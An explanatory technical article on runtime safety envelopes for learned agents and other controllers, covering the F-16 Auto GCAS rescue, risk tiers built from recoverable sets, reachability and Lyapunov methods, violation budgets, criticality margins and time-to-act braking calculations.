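# Runtime safety envelopes for learned agents: risk tiers, time to act and recovery

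## What a runtime safety envelope does

A safety envelope is the set of states or actions within which a machine may operate without intervention. A separate mechanism enforces it at runtime. The mechanism does nothing while the machine stays well inside the envelope, but near the edge it issues a warning, corrects a command or takes over control. The idea comes from control engineering and aviation, where engineers have long had to make safe use of controllers they could not fully check beforehand. Researchers now apply it to learned agents, which are systems that choose actions based on training rather than hand-written rules. Examples include a neural network that flies a drone and a language model that runs commands through software tools.

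### The F-16 incident of May 2016

A case from military aviation shows the arrangement at work, with a human pilot in place of a learned agent. On 5 May 2016, a student pilot was flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert at more than 400 knots when he lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) reports that the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft began the descent in full afterburner, according to *Point of recovery*, the U.S. Air Force's caption to the declassified cockpit footage.

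An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor, who could see the dive from his own aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so all three radio calls came within about four seconds. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since late 2014, rolled the aircraft to wings level and pulled it up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at its average rate of descent.

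The student later described the episode to the test squadron that had proved the system. In Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, he remembers starting the turn and then waking to the word "recover". He was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming and began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already acted. The warnings might well have been early enough for a pilot who was awake, but a warning works only if the pilot can respond, and he was unconscious for most of the dive. A squadron officer credited the system with saving four pilots' lives by that August. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page has since put the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, though that is the manufacturer's own figure.

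### The parts of the arrangement

Runtime assurance is the general term for letting a trusted mechanism override an unverified controller to keep the system safe. Its parts are easy to identify in the F-16.

- The *primary controller* normally chooses the commands. In the F-16 this was the student. In the systems that concern researchers today it is a learned agent.
- The *runtime monitor* is a component that tracks the running system and raises an alarm or triggers a response. The monitor in Auto GCAS continuously compares a predicted flight path with a terrain profile, which it builds from elevation data stored on board.
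- The *backup controller* is simpler or better verified than the primary one and takes over from it. The F-16's backup has a single manoeuvre, an abrupt roll to upright followed by a pull of about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.
- The *decision module* is the logic that settles, at each step, whether the primary controller or the backup is in control. In Auto GCAS it starts the recovery at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, and ends it once the danger has passed.

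An *intervention* is any response to an alarm, whether a warning, a corrected action, a handover, a recovery manoeuvre or a stop. The cockpit voice warning was therefore an intervention with the same aim as the automatic pull-up, but it could succeed only if the pilot acted on it.

In the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues summarise, the projected path of the *recovery*, with a safety margin added, must not touch the terrain. The monitor repeatedly calculates where the aircraft would go if the roll and pull began now. As long as that path clears the ground, the pilot can safely keep control for a little longer, even in a dive that looks alarming from outside.

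A safety filter keeps the system safe by passing, altering or replacing each proposed action, rather than handing over control outright. The change can be slight, so a filter might only ease off a car's accelerator where a simple switch would slam on the brakes. The vocabulary also varies between fields. In *The Safety Shell*, a study of automated driving, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) call the basic pattern "monitor-actuator" and give "doer-checker" and "shield" as other names for it.

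### Why engineers propose it for learned agents

Engineers usually establish that a controller is safe by testing it, or proving things about it, before anyone relies on it. Commercial aviation sets a high bar, requiring developers to account for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Some researchers have built neural controllers with provable safety properties, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that such systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

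Automated driving provides some evidence of what tests miss. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of disengagements, when the automated system gave up control during a supervised test drive or the human driver took it back. Only 14 percent came from faults, in which a component broke down. Another 69 percent came from what the industry calls functional insufficiencies, in which everything worked as built but the design could not cope with the circumstances. Developers can find such a weakness, repair it and test again, but they cannot tell how many others remain. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that one team published a picture of its improved pedestrian detection in which the system had missed a half-hidden pedestrian. Rare situations are also common when taken together, even though each is negligible on its own, and the roads will have changed again in five or ten years. Hanselaar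 and colleagues conclude that unknown weaknesses will remain after any practical period of development, so the vehicle needs some way to handle them as it drives.

The problem is worse for large pretrained models, because a proof needs a specification of their behaviour and nobody has written one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the machine using it behaves correctly. The paper proposes, in part, the arrangement just described, in which a runtime monitor watches a high-performance learned controller and a mechanism can switch between it and a verified safe controller held in reserve. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how well this design works. It would also keep large pretrained models from controlling the machine directly,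 which is stricter than much current practice. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, for example, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements.

The scheme is attractive because it can treat the agent as a black box. The monitor uses the system's current state and the agent's proposed command to predict the next state, then checks whether the backup could still recover from there. If so, the command goes through; if not, the backup acts. The check doesn't depend on how the agent chose its command, so the same mechanism can work with a student pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller, and that the verification gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex. This saves considerable work when developers retrain an agent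 every few months.

The burden of proof instead falls on the monitor, the backup and the decision module, and on the model of the physical world that their predictions rely on. If the real machine departs far enough from that model, guarantees derived from it no longer hold. Sensors can also miss objects, so a path that is provably clear of every detected object may still run through an undetected one. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to add confidence, and say that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed.

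Several recent robot systems use a monitor but have no trusted backup. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a separately trained model to predict what a robot's cameras should show if its actions are working. When the images differ too much from the prediction, the VLA policy already in control generates new actions. This often rescued the task in simulation, but the new actions come from the component whose reliability is in doubt, and Liu and colleagues state that their method offers no general guarantee of safety. Strictly speaking, it is monitoring with an intervention rather than runtime assurance.

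### Allowable states and recoverable states

A state can be unsafe even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall, and it has not yet broken that rule. But a crash is already certain, because the car will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds and would need more than 300 feet to stop, even if it braked at 1 g, which is roughly what good tyres can manage.

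The *allowable set* contains the states that break no safety constraint at this moment. The *recoverable set* contains only the allowable states from which a given backup can keep the system allowable from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call this the safe set.) The doomed car is in the allowable set but outside the recoverable set. The same is true of an aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader and is at 31 metres, but is closing too fast to turn away. A useful monitor has to track the edge of the recoverable set, because one that checks only for broken rules will raise its alarm at the moment of the collision. A later section defines both sets formally.

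The definition specifies "a given backup" because whether a state is recoverable depends on what can act on it. Better brakes enlarge the recoverable set and a wet road shrinks it, even if the wall stays in the same place. During the dive over Arizona, an automatic roll and pull could recover the F-16, but nobody could count on a spoken warning to do so.

Robots that handle objects show the same dependence. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that grips a block loosely and drops it where it is hard to reach. If the policy carries on, it tries repeatedly until its time runs out. If the system resets the scene instead, the task gets done, and sooner. Only success at the task is at stake in this case, not a safety rule. Still, observing the block more closely would not reveal the arm's prospects, because they depend on whether the system can reset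 the scene.

### How bad, how long, and what can still help

The designer of a runtime envelope has to determine how bad the present state is, how much time is left to act, and whether any available action can still help.

Severity comes first because it determines which responses are proportionate. Many designs sort states into *risk tiers*, graded classes that each have a permitted response. In Hanselaar and colleagues' driving system, a danger some way ahead may trigger a switch to another full driving program that can continue the journey. The system makes an emergency manoeuvre only when danger is immediate and no such program has a safe plan. The tier can depend on the surroundings as much as on the fault. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing robots as they work, gives the example of a failed grasp. In simulation the robot may try again, while a real robot holding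 something fragile may have to pause at once and wait for a human to confirm the next step.

Many learned robot policies observe the scene, choose a batch of actions and carry out the whole batch before observing again, so they can be slow to react when something goes wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example with a batch of 50 steps, each a tenth of a second long, in which an object slips in the gripper at step 15. Without a monitor, the policy can't react until step 50, three and a half seconds later. A monitor raises the alarm at step 20, but the old actions continue for three more steps while the policy computes new ones, so the correction starts at step 23. Any estimate of the time left to act has to include this computing delay, because a correction ordered on the last possible step would start too late.

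*Time-to-act* is the time left in which a given intervention can still be ordered and succeed, after subtracting the delays of sensing, decision and actuation. The term is not settled, and researchers use several others for the same or closely related quantities. Hanselaar and colleagues compute a *last safe intervention time*, the longest the vehicle can continue with its current plan before a given emergency manoeuvre would come too late. They do not subtract delays, so their figure is larger, and they compare it to what earlier driving research called "time to response". The designers of Auto GCAS used "time available", which reaches zero where a recovery would just scrape the ground. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and carry objects without gripping them, uses "latest intervention time". Other researchers measure a point in a finished run instead of a countdown. Liu and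 colleagues refer to a recovery window, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe its limit as an "irreversibility time", after which none of the tested repairs restores success. Their own measure is the *recoverability horizon*, the latest point in a recorded run from which some available intervention still succeeds with at least a stated probability. Researchers find such points afterwards by restarting a simulation from saved moments, so the points can be used to evaluate a monitor but not, by themselves, to decide when it should act.

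Intervening at the first sign of trouble may prevent late responses, but it can also do harm. Liu and colleagues observe that a single unnecessary intervention can spoil a run that was going well. Evaluations therefore report a *false-alarm rate*, the share of runs that would have succeeded on which the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a rate of zero, so the figure means little without the share of real failures that the monitor catches in time.

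Even a correct and early alarm is useless if no available action can change the outcome. A car's standard last resort is to brake, which is often enough, but Hanselaar and colleagues note that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing is not safe. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a runtime for automated driving, checks each proposed recovery manoeuvre before and while the car carries it out, and brakes conservatively if no proposal passes. Its design makes explicit that this braking does not have to pass the same check and does not carry the same assurance.

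## How states are sorted into risk tiers

A monitor needs boundaries that a computer can check to separate recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. Hobbs and colleagues write each safety rule as a function φᵢ(x) of the system's state x, chosen so that the rule holds whenever φᵢ(x) ≥ 0. For example, if two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them in metres minus 30. The allowable set contains every state where all of these functions are zero or more.

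### From rules to tiers

Control engineers use the idea of invariance to account for what happens next. A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. This depends on the controller as well as the machine, since a car that stays inside a set under hard braking may leave it under gentle braking. A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller can make it forward invariant within the limits of the brakes, motors or control surfaces. The *viability kernel* is the largest control invariant set inside the allowable set. If a system is in an allowable state outside the kernel, no controller can stop it from eventually breaking a rule.

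Hobbs and colleagues work out the kernel for a car driving straight at a wall. The car is d metres from the wall, approaches it at v metres per second, and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Stopping takes at least v²/2 metres, so the car can stop in time only if v²/2 is no greater than d, which is the same as requiring h = 2d − v² to be at least zero. At 8 metres from the wall, the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second.

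The recoverable set can be smaller than the viability kernel because it assumes one particular backup. The same tutorial also describes a vehicle that moves at constant speed, must stay on one side of a line, and has a steady left turn as its backup. If the vehicle is travelling parallel to the line, with the line on its left, the left turn first carries it towards the line and needs two turning radii of room, while a right turn would need none. Half a turning radius from the line, the vehicle is therefore inside the kernel but outside the recoverable set. Adding backup manoeuvres enlarges the recoverable set, and a system related to Auto GCAS that avoids collisions between aircraft considers nine.

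These sets give four tiers, with h measuring how far a state is inside the recoverable set:

- *Comfortable* states have h at or above some margin ε that the designer chooses. The learned agent acts freely.
- *Edge* states are still recoverable, but h has fallen below ε. The decision module brings in the backup here, because a moment later may be too late.
- *Unrecoverable* states break no rule yet, but h is negative and the backup can no longer prevent a violation. A different manoeuvre might, if the state is still in the viability kernel. Otherwise the system can only limit the damage.
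- *Violation* states have already broken a rule, so at least one φᵢ is negative.

With the margin ε set at 4, the car eight metres from the wall is comfortable up to about 3.5 metres per second, at the edge from there to 4, and unrecoverable above that. Widening the margin leaves more room for errors in the model but causes more unnecessary takeovers. In Auto GCAS, the pilot can partly control this tradeoff by selecting a "norm" mode for most flying or a "min" mode for deliberate low-level flight, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

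### Finding the edge of the recoverable set

The car has a simple formula because it has only two state variables and one rule. Most machines need a more general method, such as a *Lyapunov function*. This function assigns each state a number, similar to an amount of energy, that never rises while the backup controller is running.

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v². Under the backup, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is never positive, so if V starts at or below 1, it remains so. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse (an ellipsoid when there are more variables) that fits inside the permitted square, so a monitor can use h = 1 − V and check it with a few multiplications.

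However, the ellipse covers only about 69 percent of the square and leaves out some recoverable states. At position 0.9 and velocity −0.5, for example, V is about 1.16, so the monitor would treat the state as unrecoverable, even though the weight is already moving back towards the centre and the backup would keep it inside the square. Hobbs and colleagues warn that sets found this way can be much smaller than the largest achievable set. Lyapunov functions are also hard to find, though software can search for them when the equations of motion are polynomials.

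*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* can in principle find the boundary exactly, even with disturbances such as wind. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method as a game between the controller, which steers away from the unsafe states, and the disturbance, which pushes towards them as hard as its stated limits allow. The disturbance can respond at once to whatever the controller does, but it cannot foresee later moves. Real wind doesn't respond to the controller, so a controller that can win this game can also cope with the worst wind within those limits.

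The calculation starts from a function g(x), the distance from state x to the unsafe region, which is negative inside that region. The *value function* G(t, x) is the distance at the end of the game if both sides play perfectly from state x at time t. The end of the game is time zero, where G equals g, and the solver works backwards from there using the equation

∂G/∂t + maxₐ min_b [∇G · f(x, a, b)] = 0

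Here f describes how the system moves, a is the controller's action and b is the disturbance. The term in brackets is the rate at which motion changes the value; a is chosen to raise this rate and b to lower it. If G is negative at a state, the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe region by the end of the game.

That version checks only the final moment. A safety engineer usually wants to know whether the system could become unsafe at any time before then, and solves a closely related equation to find out. The remaining states are recoverable under every disturbance within the limits. The solution also gives the best action at each of these states, so the engineer gets a backup controller as well as the boundary. In the car example, if a slope could reduce braking by up to 0.2 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed at eight metres drops from 4 to about 3.6 metres per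 second.

Standard solvers need a lot of computation because they store the value function on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 points for each variable, three variables need a million points, six need a trillion and ten need 10²⁰. Bansal and colleagues describe several ways around this. Some systems can be split into smaller, overlapping parts that a solver handles separately, and researchers have used this method to compute sets for drone models with six and ten variables. Another method treats some variables as extra disturbances, which makes the result more cautious. Neural networks can also approximate the value function, although by 2017 researchers had mostly shown this on systems with two or three variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor while the robot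 is operating.

A boundary computed from a crude model can still be useful. Bansal and colleagues report an experiment in which a quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error inside a boundary computed from a simple point-mass model. The safety controller took over only when the boundary required it or when new measurements cast doubt on the model. The quadrotor did not crash, and during one run it backed away from a strong disturbance the researchers introduced.

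Engineers can also simulate the backup from the present state, as Auto GCAS does, without drawing the boundary. In Hobbs and colleagues' general form, a state passes if the predicted path breaks no rule for T seconds and then ends in a *backup set*, a small region known to be safe indefinitely. A car stopped in a safe place is in such a set, and so is an aircraft flying a clear holding circle. If the path didn't have to end in a backup set, a simulation that stopped just before a crash would look safe. Requiring the path to satisfy every rule by some margin separates comfortable states from edge states.

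Simulation works well with many variables and with obstacles that appear without warning, because the monitor only has to update its inputs. However, predictions become less accurate further ahead, and the monitor normally checks the path at separate instants, so it could miss a brief violation between checks. A larger backup set helps because the simulated path can be shorter.

### Budgets for time outside normal limits

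All the methods so far assume that a rule either holds or doesn't, which can be too strict in an emergency. A pilot who has lost engine power may have to leave the normal speed range to reach the only landing site available. Allowing any speed would also be dangerous, since the aircraft could stall or suffer structural failure.

Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, divide states into three regions. The aircraft may stay in the *nominal* region indefinitely, may enter the *degraded* region for a limited time, and must never enter the *critical* region. A *violation cost* ℓ sets a price per second. It is zero in the nominal region and positive in the degraded one, where it can rise with severity. Adding it up over the flight gives the total

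J = ∫₀^τ ℓ(s, x(s)) ds

where τ is the moment of landing. The total must not exceed a budget Q.

Suppose a delivery drone's motors should stay below 80 °C and must never exceed 100 °C. Between those limits, the drone incurs a penalty of (temperature − 80)/20 per second, with a total budget of 3. It can reach a landing pad by running its motors at 90 °C for five seconds, which uses 2.5 of the budget. A steeper route takes only four seconds but heats the motors to 98 °C. Its penalty is 3.6, so it is not allowed, even though it never reaches the critical region above 100 °C. After the first route, the drone has 0.5 left. Another two seconds at 90 °C would add 1 and exceed the budget, so whether a temperature is acceptable depends on how much of the budget the drone has already used.

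A state's tier therefore depends on what the system has already done. Mballo and colleagues treat the remaining budget as an extra state variable, which starts at Q and falls at the rate ℓ. This allows Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to handle the problem, but adds a dimension to the grid. The resulting *emergency landing envelope* contains the states from which the aircraft can land in time in the nominal region, without entering the critical region or exceeding the budget, under any disturbance within the limits.

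The approach builds on *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025), where the cost was the same throughout the degraded region, so the budget limited the time spent there. The 2026 version can assign a higher cost to worse states. In its main example, the cost is close to zero for tiny excursions and rises towards 1 per second as the aircraft moves further from the nominal region. A parameter λ controls how steeply it rises.

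The main theoretical result is that the envelope is monotonic in λ. Raising λ can never enlarge the envelope, because a landing that stays within budget at a high λ also stays within budget at a lower one. Mballo and colleagues also prove that the boundary moves continuously, so a small change in λ cannot make the envelope jump in size. A designer who wants the largest envelope that meets some safety requirement can therefore find the right λ by repeatedly halving a search interval.

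The simulated test used a simple model of a fixed-wing aircraft without propulsion, at altitudes up to 36 metres. The nominal airspeed was 66 to 79 metres per second, and the aircraft could fly at 61 to 84 with a penalty. Its only control was the angle at which the wing met the air, and it had to touch down with a descent rate of at most 0.91 metres per second. With a budget of 5, the envelope could contain at most 35 percent of the degraded region. The search selected λ = 3.66, which guaranteed a landing from as high as 33.46 metres. At 30 metres, every state from which the aircraft could land safely was in the degraded region, for all three values of λ tested (0, 3.66 and 25). A monitor that allowed only nominal flight would have classified all of those states as unrecoverable.

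The budget of 5 was fairly generous. The cost never exceeds 1 per second, so the budget allowed at least five seconds outside the nominal region, and the computed envelope stopped growing after about ten seconds of flight. The 35 percent limit applies to the share of degraded states in the envelope, not to the time any single landing spends in them. Mballo and colleagues leave measures based on the worst landing path to future work. They have no systematic way to choose the cost function, so the envelope's quality depends on the designer's judgement of how much harm each second does. The grid also scales poorly, which makes it harder to use more realistic aircraft models.

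### Tiers built from scores

Set-based methods need a model of how the system moves and a clear definition of what is unsafe. Without these, a designer can score each situation by how bad a mistake would be. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) do this for agents that learn from rewards in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game Pong, a wrong move can lose a point when the ball is next to the paddle but hardly matters while the ball is far away.

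*True criticality* is the expected loss of reward if the agent takes n random actions now and then returns to its usual policy. Researchers can estimate it in a game by saving the state at one moment, replaying from there many times with different random actions, and averaging the drop in reward. This is too slow to do while the agent is operating, and it needs a simulator that can return to a saved state or replay the game up to that state.

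A running monitor therefore needs a quick substitute, or *proxy*. Grushin and colleagues use the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the agent's own network gives to the available actions, since a wide gap suggests that the choice matters. At one moment in each of 1,000 episodes of Beamrider, a shooting game, they compared the proxy with true criticality for between 1 and 32 random actions. They used the results to build a table that converts the proxy into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent could take without reducing the expected reward by more than a chosen tolerance, with about 95 percent confidence. A designer can turn the margin into tiers, for example by calling a human when it reaches zero.

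A shorter paper by the same team, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports how the margin behaved before the agent's ship was destroyed. The researchers trained one agent with a method called A3C and another with APE-X. At a tolerance of 1 unit of reward, the average margins were:

| Agent | Whole game | Four steps before destruction | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
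| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Four steps before the end, the A3C agent's margin was already well below average, but the APE-X agent's margin had hardly changed. A monitor using the APE-X agent's margin would therefore have given very little warning.

For the A3C agent, 47 percent of losses came at moments ranked in the most critical 5 percent, compared with 22 percent for APE-X. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising only 5 percent of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. This is best read as an upper limit. They took the criticality score just before the ship was destroyed, so a supervisor would have had almost no time to find a saving move, and the experiment did not test whether one existed.

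Under this definition, true criticality is close to zero when the agent is completely safe, but also when a crash is already certain, because random actions can no longer make things worse. A low score therefore cannot separate the comfortable tier from the unrecoverable one. The proxy also comes from the network that the monitor is supposed to check. One Pong agent won almost every point, yet its network appeared to underestimate how much some situations mattered. Grushin and colleagues also removed the 5 percent of samples with the highest proxy values before building their tables, to keep the statistics reliable, so the most extreme scores can fall outside the tables.

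### What each boundary guarantees

These methods make different promises, and each promise depends on something the designer has to get right.

| Boundary | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov ellipsoid | The backup can keep every state inside it safe indefinitely | An accurate model of the system |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value function | The best control can keep the system safe against every disturbance within stated limits | An accurate model, correct limits and a fine enough grid |
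| Simulated backup | This backup can recover from this state | An accurate prediction and a backup set that really is safe |
| Violation budget | The aircraft can land within its budget and without entering the critical region | The same as Hamilton-Jacobi, plus a cost function that reflects real harm |
| Criticality-based margin | In about 95 percent of situations with this score, the average loss stays within a tolerance | Conditions like those in the sampled episodes |

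The criticality-based margin is weaker than its 95 percent suggests because it limits only the average loss, which can stay small even if a few sequences of random actions are disastrous. It also measures loss in terms of reward, which may not include everything that people would count as harm. But it needs no equations of motion. A simulator is enough to build the table, and the monitor then only has to look up a number.

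### Envelopes that people adjust

In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) considers how people could oversee systems that have neither equations of motion nor a useful simulator. He argues that having a human approve every decision would remove the speed that makes machine learning worth using, but that leaving the system unsupervised is unsafe because it may not detect when its circumstances change.

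He places his proposal between two existing approaches. One is a provable envelope, such as the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for automated driving. Under these rules, a car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys the rules, none will collide. The states that satisfy the rules form a recoverable set, with braking as the backup. The other approach is the circuit breaker on a financial market, which limits how far prices can move and uses no model of why they are moving.

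In a *dynamic safety envelope*, automated tools watch for changes in the system's surroundings, and people adjust the limits at their own pace. Manheim gives the example of software that learns from live data and bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker could feed it misleading messages that train it to ban innocent users. If a statistical test detected that the messages had changed, the software could stop and wait for review, or leave the new data out of its training. The envelope could also require human approval before the software suspends certain kinds of account.

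This proposal lets people move the edge of the allowable set while the system is running. The methods above mostly assume that the edge stays fixed after they compute which states are recoverable, so moving it can make a recoverable state unrecoverable. For example, the car eight metres from the wall at 3.4 metres per second is in the comfortable tier. If an overseer decides that it must now stop three metres short of the wall, h drops from about 4.4 to −1.6, and the car becomes unrecoverable although its position and speed are the same. An adjustable envelope therefore needs a check, before new limits take effect, that the system can still meet them from its current state. This matters less for the account-banning software, which can simply stop, than for a moving vehicle.

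Manheim's scheme also depends on a person or system noticing the change, and an attacker who altered the messages gradually might escape the statistical test. A formal guarantee doesn't require detecting each disturbance, but it does require a limit on how large disturbances can be, and nobody can reliably set that limit for what a determined opponent might write.

Formal envelopes can become outdated too. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe automatic emergency braking in terms of invariance, which means that braking that begins inside the envelope must keep the car inside it. But they also say that engineers are uncertain about the envelope itself, because nobody can fully specify an open road and conditions change over time. They add that emergency braking has to work faster than a person can react. Both points are compatible with Manheim's division of labour, in which people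 revise the limits and the machine makes the split-second decisions.

Manheim calls his proposal a stop-gap that might make systems marginally safer, and in 2018 he knew of no system of this kind. The monotonicity result of Mballo and colleagues shows what an overseer would gain from a formal model. Someone who raises λ knows in advance that the envelope cannot grow and will not suddenly collapse, whereas someone who tightens the rules for banning accounts has to wait to see the effect.

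## Computing the time left to act

Once a monitor has determined that a backup could still save the system, it must compute how much longer that will be true. The function h from the previous section is not enough to compute this time. For the car that brakes at 1 metre per second squared, h = 2d − v². At 8 metres from the wall and 3 metres per second, h is 7 and the car must start braking within about 1.2 seconds. At 4 metres and 1 metre per second, h is also 7, but the car has 3.5 seconds.

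### From the last safe moment to time-to-act

Suppose the agent keeps control for another θ seconds and the backup then takes over. The last safe intervention time, θ*, is the largest θ for which the system breaks no rule, either before the takeover or after it:

θ* = max { θ ≥ 0 : φᵢ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every rule i and every later time t }

Here x(t) is the predicted path if the agent stays in control until θ and the backup takes over from then on. If no θ qualifies, not even zero, it is already too late to switch to this backup.

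An order to the backup doesn't take effect at once. The sensor readings are slightly old when they arrive, the monitor needs time to compute, the command has to cross a network, and the brakes have to build up pressure. Time-to-act subtracts all of this:

time-to-act = θ* − (sensing delay + decision delay + communication delay + actuation delay)

The agent stays in control during these delays, so the prediction has to cover what it does in them.

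*REACT* (2025), a collision-warning system for cars, had an average response latency of 35 to 50 milliseconds on embedded hardware. Actuation can take longer; Hanselaar and colleagues allow 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for it. A monitor that runs at fixed intervals may also detect a danger up to one interval late, which in their design typically adds 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. A safety calculation should use the longest delay the system can produce, because some responses will be slower than the average.

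### What time to collision leaves out

Time to collision is an older and simpler measure, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, defines it in its test protocol *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* as the time before the test vehicle strikes its target if both keep their present speed. For a stationary obstacle, it is the distance to the obstacle divided by the vehicle's speed.

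Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, object that this number contains no information about possible evasive manoeuvres. The gap is easy to see for a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v from distance d, with a backup that brakes at a constant rate a. Stopping takes v²/2a metres, so

θ* = d/v − v/(2a)

The first term is the time to collision. The second term, which time to collision leaves out, grows with speed. If two cars are three seconds from an obstacle and can both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the one travelling at 10 metres per second can wait about 2.4 seconds before braking, while the one travelling at 40 can wait only half a second.

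Time to collision can also fail to show a danger. When one car follows another at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even if the cars are five metres apart on a motorway.

### A braking example

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. Its backup is full braking, at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, and the delays add up to 0.4 seconds. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it can travel another 35 metres before the brakes must take hold. That takes 1.75 seconds, so after subtracting the delays, the monitor has 1.35 seconds to give the order.

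On a wet road, where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. It can travel only 10 metres before it must start braking. That takes half a second, and the monitor has a tenth of a second to give the order to brake.

Both calculations assume that the agent holds its speed. Suppose instead that it may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the backup takes over. On the dry road, the car then covers 20θ + 1.5θ² metres before the takeover and (20 + 3θ)²/16 metres while stopping. The two distances add up to 60 metres when θ is about 1.17 seconds.

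| Road and agent | Time to collision at present speed | Last safe intervention time | Time-to-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, constant speed | 3 s | 1.75 s | 1.35 s |
| Wet, constant speed | 3 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Dry, may accelerate | 3 s | 1.17 s | 0.77 s |
| Wet, may accelerate | 3 s | 0.28 s | −0.12 s |

In the last row, the monitor can no longer be sure of stopping the car, because the agent could accelerate during the delay.

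The gap and the speed are the same in every row, so the differences in time left come from the backup, the delays and what the agent is allowed to do before the takeover. Designers can change any of these three. On the dry road, forbidding the agent to accelerate when an obstacle is ahead gains 0.58 seconds, more than eliminating every delay would.

Small timing errors can cause a collision. If the designer forgets the 0.4-second delay on the dry road and the monitor triggers braking at 1.75 seconds, the car has only 17 metres left when the brakes take hold. It hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second, more than half its original speed.

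Engineers can check a range of delays at once instead of relying on a single figure. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) does this for an emergency braking system in a three-car scenario. Its software computes every position the cars could reach, across ranges of starting gaps and reaction times, and tests whether they always stay at least two metres apart. When they may collide, it gives an upper estimate of the impact speed, which was 9 metres per second in one case.

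### A safe distance with the response time built in

With a learned agent, the assumption about behaviour is the hardest one to justify. One solution is to assume the worst that the vehicle's limits permit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do this in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules that the previous section described as a provable envelope. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

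d_min = max { 0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B) }

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's acceleration during that time is at most a, and it must then brake at a rate of at least b. B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives the distance it needs to stop after that. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers as it stops.

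When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may do anything for ρ seconds as long as it doesn't accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A proof by induction shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. Every dangerous episode begins when the gap stops being safe, with just enough room left for the delay and the braking. The episode therefore ends without a collision, and the next one must also begin from a safe gap.

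The rule needs a response time because no real car reacts instantly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, stresses that the car may behave in any way during this time and that the worst case is maximum acceleration. This suits a learned agent because the monitor doesn't have to predict the agent's choices, provided that something reliable limits how hard the vehicle can accelerate.

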